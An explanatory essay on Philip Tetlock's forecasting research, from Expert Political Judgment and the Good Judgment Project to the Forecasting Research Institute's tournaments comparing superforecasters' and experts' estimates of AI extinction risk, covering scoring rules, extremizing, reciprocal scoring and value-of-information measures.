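# Philip Tetlock on superforecasting and why experts disagree about AI risk

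## How Tetlock measured expert judgment and found superforecasters, 1984 to 2015

Philip Tetlock is a Canadian-American political psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Since the mid-1980s he has asked people to put numbers on their predictions about world affairs, then scored the predictions once the outcomes were known. His first long study, published in 2005, became known for showing how badly experts predict. In a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, a small group of amateurs predicted with unusual accuracy, and he named them superforecasters. In 2022 he and his colleagues asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate the chance of human extinction, and the two groups' estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) remained far apart. How much weight to give the superforecasters' estimates depends partly on what the earlier studies established.

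Tetlock's work began with a basic disagreement among highly respected analysts in the 1980s about how the Cold War was going and what would follow, which the economist Tim Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Nobody had scored the analysts' predictions, and events alone did not settle the matter because forecasters could explain away their misses. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two stock defences, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Tetlock had recently gained tenure, and according to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he used it to start a project that would take most of two decades.

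Vague wording caused much of the trouble. At a conference panel that Harvard Kennedy School (2026) wrote up, Tetlock gave the example of "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. An analyst who uses the phrase can take credit if the event happens and avoid blame if it doesn't. Tetlock added that eminent forecasters have little incentive to be clearer, since giving an explicit number can lower their status and seldom raises it.

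Vague words also mislead the people who have to act on them. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the case of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly thought the phrase meant better odds.

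### How the scoring works

Tetlock's tournaments came to use the Brier score, a measure from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better.

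Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and so does reporting 50%. For any belief *q* and report *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

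A good score depends on two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely will occur. Resolution is the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that will not. In a town where it rains one day in four, a forecaster who says 25% every morning has perfect calibration but no resolution, because the forecast doesn't help people tell which days will be rainy.

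### *Expert Political Judgment*

Tetlock's 2005 book reports on 284 experts he questioned between 1984 and 2003. They included professors, officials and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxist to free-market. His basic method, as the blogger Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, was to have each expert divide ten points among three possible outcomes. For example, a government could lose ground, keep its position or strengthen it at the next election, and growth could be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Most accounts give a total of about 28,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000, probably because it counts each of the three ratings as a prediction.

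The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and, according to a summary in the online debate magazine Cato Unbound, slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Forecasts were least accurate on questions three to five years out. Tetlock later told Wharton's business magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that the major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident".

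The common summary of the book, that experts know nothing, goes too far. In a separate review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins points out that the experts predicted badly but other people did worse, and that algorithms and statistical models beat the experts. Tetlock and colleagues caution that the study may have underestimated how well experts can predict, because little depended on their predictions. There were no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity to get them to take part.

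Some of the 284 did better than others, and their political views did not explain the difference. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing. In the passage reprinted in The Scholar's Stage's *Foxes, Hedgehogs, and Forecasting*, hedgehogs "aggressively extend the explanatory reach" of their one idea. Foxes hold their views more tentatively and draw on several frameworks. Foxes predicted significantly better, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions within their own field.

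This contrast goes back to the 1970s, when Tetlock, then a student, studied diplomatic messages with the psychologist Peter Suedfeld. They rated the messages for "integrative complexity", which is how far a writer recognises several sides of a question and then connects them. In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), Tetlock explains it as thinking on the one hand, on the other hand, and then synthesising the two. He feels closer to the foxes, but in the same interview he allows that great achievements in science often come from hedgehogs, so the style of thought that improves the average forecast may not be the one that helps someone spot something new.

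### The Good Judgment Project

The next study tested how good forecasting could get. It was sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency created in 2006 after the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. IARPA invited five university-based teams to compete at forecasting the kind of question that intelligence analysts face, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone or whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office by a given date. The team with the lowest Brier scores would win. From 2011 to 2015, the programme drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016).

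Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, and ran it as an experiment. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests. The researchers then randomly assigned them to different training and working arrangements. Some received no training, and others received a module of about 45 minutes. The more effective version of the module taught them to begin with a reference class (how often has this sort of thing happened before?), average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, some alone but able to see other people's forecasts, and some in teams that could argue and share news online. Volunteers received a small payment that did not depend on their accuracy,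 but leader boards ranked them by it.

At the end of the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, sixty people, into five elite teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. The table gives the average scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The figures are half those reported by Mellers and colleagues, who used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

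| Condition, year 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training improved accuracy a little, and working in teams improved it more. The superforecasters were far more accurate than everyone else. In the first week a question was open, they were already about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in its last week. They did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if luck had put them at the top in the first. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that this held for two years in a row.

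It is harder to say how much of this came from grouping them, because every top performer who carried on went into an elite team. The experiment had no comparison group of equally good people who worked alone or never learned that they were "super", and Tetlock and colleagues listed this as an open question. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. Frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy across 743 participants.

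Superforecasters were also good at distinguishing between similar probabilities. Their accuracy fell when researchers rounded their answers to the nearest tenth, which suggests that the difference between 60% and 65% was meaningful. Tetlock estimates that the best forecasters can tell apart 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty on such questions, while the scale that American intelligence analysts use has seven.

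The best forecasters still missed some events. One question in 2011 was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on that question, worse than untrained people working alone.

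### Combining the forecasts

The Good Judgment Project won by a wide margin. Its best method put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and Tetlock and colleagues report that it beat the plain average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. They attributed roughly 10% each to better recruits, to training, and to teams and markets. Statistical methods of combining forecasts added another 35%, the largest single gain.

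The central step is extremizing, which means pushing the crowd's average away from 50%. If the average is 70%, the odds are about 2.33 to 1. An exponent of 2 squares them to about 5.44 to 1, a probability of about 84%. An average of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so it doesn't change. Extremizing makes sense because each person has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. If people with different information all lean the same way, their combined knowledge supports more confidence than any of them expressed. Tetlock describes the method as extremizing "to the degree that people who normally disagree, agree". If everyone has read the same article, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and extremizing can make the forecast worse. If the event then doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.71 for a forecast of 84%, compared with 0.49 for 70%. The project therefore estimated the exponent from data.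 It also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records.

Tetlock learned how good the composite forecast was by trying to improve on it. He entered the tournament in 2012 with access to the composite, which was beating 99.8% of the people whose forecasts went into it. He could have copied it, but he adjusted it on some questions where he judged it too aggressive. By his own account, he finished around the middle of the superforecasters.

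Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers (2021) later studied why accuracy had risen by separating forecasting error into bias (a consistent lean too high or too low), lack of information, and noise (scatter unrelated to the outcome). They found that superforecasters' advantage came more from reducing noise than from reducing bias or extracting more information.

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner presented this research to a wide public in *Superforecasting* (2015). The book is much more optimistic than *Expert Political Judgment*, partly because the tournament's questions covered shorter periods. Its longest forecasts looked about a year ahead, roughly as far as the shortest ones in the earlier study. Superforecasters therefore became famous for predicting events months away, whereas forecasters in the 2022 tournament would answer questions about the year 2100.

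### Do superforecasters beat experts?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret material. The claim goes back at least to a November 2013 column by David Ignatius in the *Washington Post*, and the Long Now Foundation repeats it in an account of a later talk by Tetlock. If it were true, it would be a strong reason to prefer superforecasters to specialists on other subjects too, including AI.

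In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022) reviewed every study they could find that compared the two groups. They traced the claim to an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project's most accurate algorithm with an internal prediction market, where analysts traded on outcomes and the price served as the group's forecast. Across 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the algorithm outperformed the market by 34.7%.

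Leech and Yagudin object that the two groups' forecasts were combined in different ways. The algorithm weighted the amateurs by their past accuracy, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts used a prediction market with apparently little trading, and such markets do worse than a well-combined poll. Since the choice of algorithm made such a large difference within the Good Judgment Project itself, it could account for much of the gap. In the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin write that when they looked at amateurs who also traded in a market, the advantage shrank to 10% and was not statistically significant. The plain average of the amateurs' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

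The winning algorithm drew on both regular forecasters and superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin's first version said that the winners were superforecasters, and they corrected it after a reader objected. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment Inc., confirmed that the algorithm used both groups and that no direct comparison of superforecasters with the analysts' market exists. They argue indirectly that a market of superforecasters might well have beaten the analysts too, because a year later such a market was about as accurate as the same algorithm. That is reasonable, but it combines results from different years and questions.

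It is unclear whether the analysts were experts on what they were forecasting. A commenter on the review asked whether the market might have had a specialist in the Horn of Africa guessing at the price of the rouble. The market could also have overstated how well analysts in general forecast. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) notes that the traders were a small, self-selected part of the analytic workforce, and perhaps better than their colleagues at this sort of task.

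Leech and Yagudin are 99% confident that top forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They suspect, on thin evidence, that the very best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probabilistic forecasting. In a project with 217 questions on infectious disease, experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. These results seem to be better evidence for teaching specialists to forecast than for preferring generalists. Leech and Yagudin are only 40% confident that subject knowledge helps more in complicated technical fields, such as machine learning, but that possibility bears directly on whose estimates of AI risk to prefer.

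By then the method had spread beyond universities. Good Judgment Inc. began selling superforecasters' predictions and training in 2015. The British government set up a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, modelled on the American one, and in 2020 Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, told journalists to read Tetlock's book instead of listening to pundits. Effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, took up forecasting with particular enthusiasm, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, paid for Leech and Yagudin's review. One reader, Stephen Clare, welcomed the review as a correction. He wrote that the idea that generalist forecasters are the best source on almost any question had become "too much of a community shibboleth".

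## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Good Judgment Project could tell its forecasters how they had done within about a year. Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can't provide such feedback, because most of the forecasters will have died by then and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity went extinct. Before asking superforecasters about extinction, Tetlock and his colleagues had to consider whether forecasting skill lasts over long periods and how to reward careful answers to questions that nobody can yet score.

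### How accuracy falls with distance

Open Philanthropy noted that many old predictions about the distant future are too imprecise to judge or depend on information that is hard to find. Tetlock had a small set that he could score. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his first study, he had asked specialists and well-educated generalists about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 all those periods had ended, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, compared the answers with what had happened. They chose two slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance: which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and which borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

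Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than everyone else, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092). A follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the proliferation specialists' score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. The score for border forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Projecting that decline forward, the researchers estimated that border forecasts would become no better than answering 50% to everything soon after the fifty-year mark.

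The evidence is thin, because only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought the chance was 3% had to round it to zero. Tetlock and colleagues admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps when causes are regular but not obvious, which fits the building of atomic bombs better than the breakup of states. It is unclear whether AI risk is more like the building of atomic bombs or the breakup of states.

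The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave an average of 11% for the next 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. The two groups' estimates for the next hundred years were 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate did not narrow the estimate for 2097. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier scores, 0.85 against 0.73.

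People also often miscalculate risks over long periods. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year and each year is independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most people in the study who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised their estimates too little for the longer periods.

### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for disasters. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) used the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that single-number forecasts mislead when a variable is fat-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the total harm.

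A yes-or-no forecast gives the chance that a loss will pass some threshold, but not how far past it the loss will go. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) counts the result of a referendum as a yes-or-no matter but not its economic effects, and it excludes everything in epidemiology. Suppose *P*(*K*) is the probability that an event kills more than *K* people. The expected number of deaths from events above that threshold is

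*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

The first term treats every such event as if it killed exactly *K* people, and the integral adds the deaths beyond *K*. For a 5% chance of more than a million deaths, the first term is 50,000. If the probability of larger events falls with the cube of their size, the integral adds 25,000. If it falls with their size to the power 1.1, the integral adds 500,000. A forecaster who correctly said 5% in both cases would have missed most of the danger in the second. For wars and pandemics, Taleb puts the power below 1, which makes the integral infinite. Taleb (2019) says in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that a good record on yes-or-no questions could even be a bad sign under some distributions.

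Taleb's side called superforecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the programme had never tried to measure extreme losses. It was meant to help intelligence analysts, and its question writers picked events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. The paper compared dismissing the programme to dismissing scientists who improve human eyesight by 30% because people still cannot spot predators miles away.

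Tetlock and colleagues argue that no government can prepare for every catastrophe someone can imagine, such as those feared from genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Officials who decide which ones to ignore are judging probabilities even if they don't write down a number, so it is worth trying to make those judgements more accurate. However, Tetlock and colleagues concede that they do not know how much their methods can improve estimates of very rare events, and they expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events get rarer.

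That did not satisfy the critics. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) showed that a small error in a probability can correspond to an unlimited error in the size of the loss. They asked for proof that refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision, and wondered why such good forecasters were not rich. Taleb and Tetlock also disagree about a paper they wrote together in 2013. Tetlock cites it for the claim that their approaches complement each other, while Taleb says its claim is "the exact opposite".

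Taleb's point about size applies less to extinction than to pandemics, because extinction does not vary in size. It applies more to the 2022 tournament's question about catastrophe, in which the death of 11% of humanity and the death of 90% counted as the same event. The lack of any track record is a problem for both questions. So is the Brier score, which hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores almost zero. For extreme risks, Tetlock has suggested using a logarithmic score, though it too can be calculated only once the outcome is known. This score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so if the event occurs, the forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 4.6 and the forecast of 0.01% receives a penalty of 9.2.

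### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and his co-authors included Tetlock and Mellers. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that do not communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize is larger when the squared gap between the prediction and that median is smaller. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about 2100.

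Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. If you expect the other team to try hard to find the truth, your best guess at its answer is your own best estimate of the truth.

But the payment depends only on agreement. Karger and his co-authors illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three match. Each answer is stable once everyone gives it, because anyone who alone changes their answer loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person always does the work, and believe that serious work would lead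 everyone to the same figure, only 500 million is stable. On AI risk, it is doubtful that serious work would lead everyone to the same figure, since people who have studied the subject for years reach very different ones.

Someone who thinks that the other team is too optimistic also does best by reporting the optimistic number. The proposed remedy is to recruit people whose records suggest that they aren't biased, but this is hard to establish for forecasts of extinction. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language likewise scores best by ignoring it if nobody on the other team will have seen it. Larger teams reduce this problem because someone is more likely to find the article. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This helps with facts that someone can look up, but a large team can still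 share a mistaken assumption.

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win money for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for people paid for accuracy, −0.52 for people paid for matching the superforecasters and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, people paid for accuracy did slightly better than people paid for matching. The experiment therefore showed that reciprocal scoring could motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring on questions that would be settled in less than four weeks. It is much weaker evidence that a consensus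 about the year 2100 will be close to the truth.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, March 2022) proposed a new kind of forecasting tournament. Scores based on real outcomes would remain the "gold standard", but where outcomes were too far off, forecasters would predict other people's judgements as a "silver standard". The plan listed ten challenges, including finding questions worth asking, mixing generalists with specialists, giving people practice with probabilities below 1%, and avoiding questions that might help someone cause a disaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expected forecasters who were good over one to five years to help by noticing warning signs early enough for governments to act, and did not assume that anyone could see decades ahead.

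Tetlock co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to do this sort of work, with Karger as research director. From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some FRI posts reverse those counts, but they must be wrong, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI. The experts came from fields such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear policy, and analysts classified them by publications and work history.

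The tournament had 172 questions. Over four stages, participants revised their individual forecasts while working in teams, and each team wrote up its main arguments for and against. For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They earned a higher reciprocal score by predicting those groups accurately, according to a post on the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants could also win prizes for good written reasons, and bonuses for being both persuasive and good at predicting others. This design meant that nobody had to shift their own forecast towards the consensus to win money, but also that the reciprocal score did not directly reward the accuracy of anyone's own long-range forecast.

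The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction includes any case in which fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

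The experts in the first two rows come from all the fields, while the AI figures come from about thirty AI specialists. People sometimes confuse the two sets of numbers. Karger himself gave the totals for extinction from all causes, 6% and 1%, as the forecasts for extinction caused by AI in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

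The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The ratio between their AI estimates was largest in the near term. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%), while their estimate for 2100 was about eight times as high. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide another $10,000 or another hundred researchers among the risks.

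The Forecasting Research Institute (2023) reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Participants commenting on the announcement described practical difficulties. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and waiting more than a week for replies from a team of mostly anonymous users.

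People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure and 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters. That might be a reason to trust the lower numbers if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

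Another, simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Someone whose estimate is far above the median will therefore probably guess the median badly, whether or not the high estimate is right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, found that people with strong concerns about AI did overestimate how worried others were.

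### How much the numbers can bear

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists were worried about AI before the tournament began. Dropouts may have skewed the sample further, because 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that specialists willing to spend months on an unusual project about the end of the world might also be unusually open to arguments that it is coming. If so, the 3% figure overstates what AI specialists in general believed, but that would not show that the superforecasters were right. Hadshar lists a forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, of 1.9% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median.

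The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate FRI survey of the public, people who gave a percentage put the chance of extinction at 5%, while people who gave odds put it at 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference. Comments on the survey suggest that examples of very unlikely events, as well as the odds format, may have lowered the second figure. An FRI employee was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be weaker among tournament participants, because the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much weaker effect could still exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

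The study's margins of error do not cover this problem. A reader calculated that the top of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk was only twice the bottom. Another pointed out that the interval reflects uncertainty about the group's median opinion, not how unsure each forecaster was. Evaluators for the Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, asked for more statistical measures and inference in the working paper. After the paper appeared in a journal, the Unjournal had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compare the versions. Claude concluded that some changes might reflect the reviews but that the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including the request for more statistics. The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators might be mistaken.

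A critical essay, *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, argues that the long-range numbers "read more like opinion polls" than forecasts. That seems a fair description of the figures for 2100, though this poll was unusually careful, since people spent months writing out and defending their reasons. FRI also designed the tournament to test whether the figures deserve more weight than a poll. It hopes to learn whether forecasters who do well early continue to do well later by comparing the same people's accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

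## Why the two sides stayed apart on AI

Four months of argument in the XPT barely narrowed the gap on AI. Several explanations are possible, and FRI has tested some of them.

### Too little exposure to the arguments

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, offered one explanation in July 2023. He wrote that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was probably too little to absorb them. He thought this might be true even of some AI experts, such as those who made robot arms. FRI published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in March 2024. The paper quotes Alexander and describes a study from April and May 2023 that gave a smaller group much more time.

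The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together on the question that divides them. Some feuding researchers had designed experiments together by 1988, but the method's best-known champion was the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argued in 2003 that it would bring science closer to the ideal of "a cumulative social product". Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) explain in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* that rival researchers can go on publishing conflicting results for years, sometimes because they use the same word for different things. Agreeing on measures in advance makes it harder for either side to explain away the result, as Tetlock had complained that the Cold War analysts did.

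The method seldom converts anyone. Isch and colleagues heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, and few had abandoned their original theory. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". All 29 had worked on projects that were published or close to publication, so the survey probably missed the worst experiences.

For the 2023 study, FRI recruited eleven skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Over eight weeks, the skeptics and concerned participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each tried to summarise the other's views. The skeptics also read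 Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics had little to do with that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI risk that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4.

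This is good evidence against Alexander's explanation, at least for these skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues also report that each side could summarise the other's best arguments, though they judged the summaries themselves. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence on this point "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. The study was a weaker test of the reverse possibility, that worried experts had spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics, because the concerned group put in fewer than half as many hours as the skeptics.

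The participants were not typical of either profession. FRI chose them because they disagreed strongly. It found the concerned group through the wider effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The starting estimate of 25% is therefore weak evidence of what AI specialists in general believe. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction was 3%.

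### Different expectations for 2030

People who understand each other's arguments may still expect different things to happen in the next few years. If that were the main source of disagreement, they should agree about the risk once they assume that a particular event has or hasn't happened. FRI called such events cruxes. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. Nearly all the questions would resolve by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

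The researchers then used two measures. Value of information is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from finding out whether the crux happened. Let *u* be the person's current estimate of the risk, *c* the probability of the crux, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ the estimates of risk if the crux does or doesn't happen. The value of information is

*c* × *D*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*u*₀, *u*),

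where *D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). *D* is the expected improvement in someone's logarithmic score from replacing the estimate *q* with *p*, if *p* is right. The logarithmic scale makes a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would in percentage points.

Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't, which averages out to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). With logarithms to base 10, *D* is about 0.054 for the fall and 0.0025 for the rise, so the crux has a value of information of about 0.013. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a value of 0.244 for this person, so the crux provides about 5% of the maximum. The median concerned participant found the best question on the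 list roughly that useful. For the median skeptic, the best question provided nearly 10% of the maximum, but that maximum was much smaller because someone who is almost sure of the answer has little left to learn.

Value of discrimination measures whether resolving a crux would bring two people closer to agreement. It is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after the crux resolves, so a positive value means they should converge. The researchers measure disagreement by adding up how much each person's logarithmic score would improve if they adopted the other's estimate and the other were right. When two people give the crux different probabilities, the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds.

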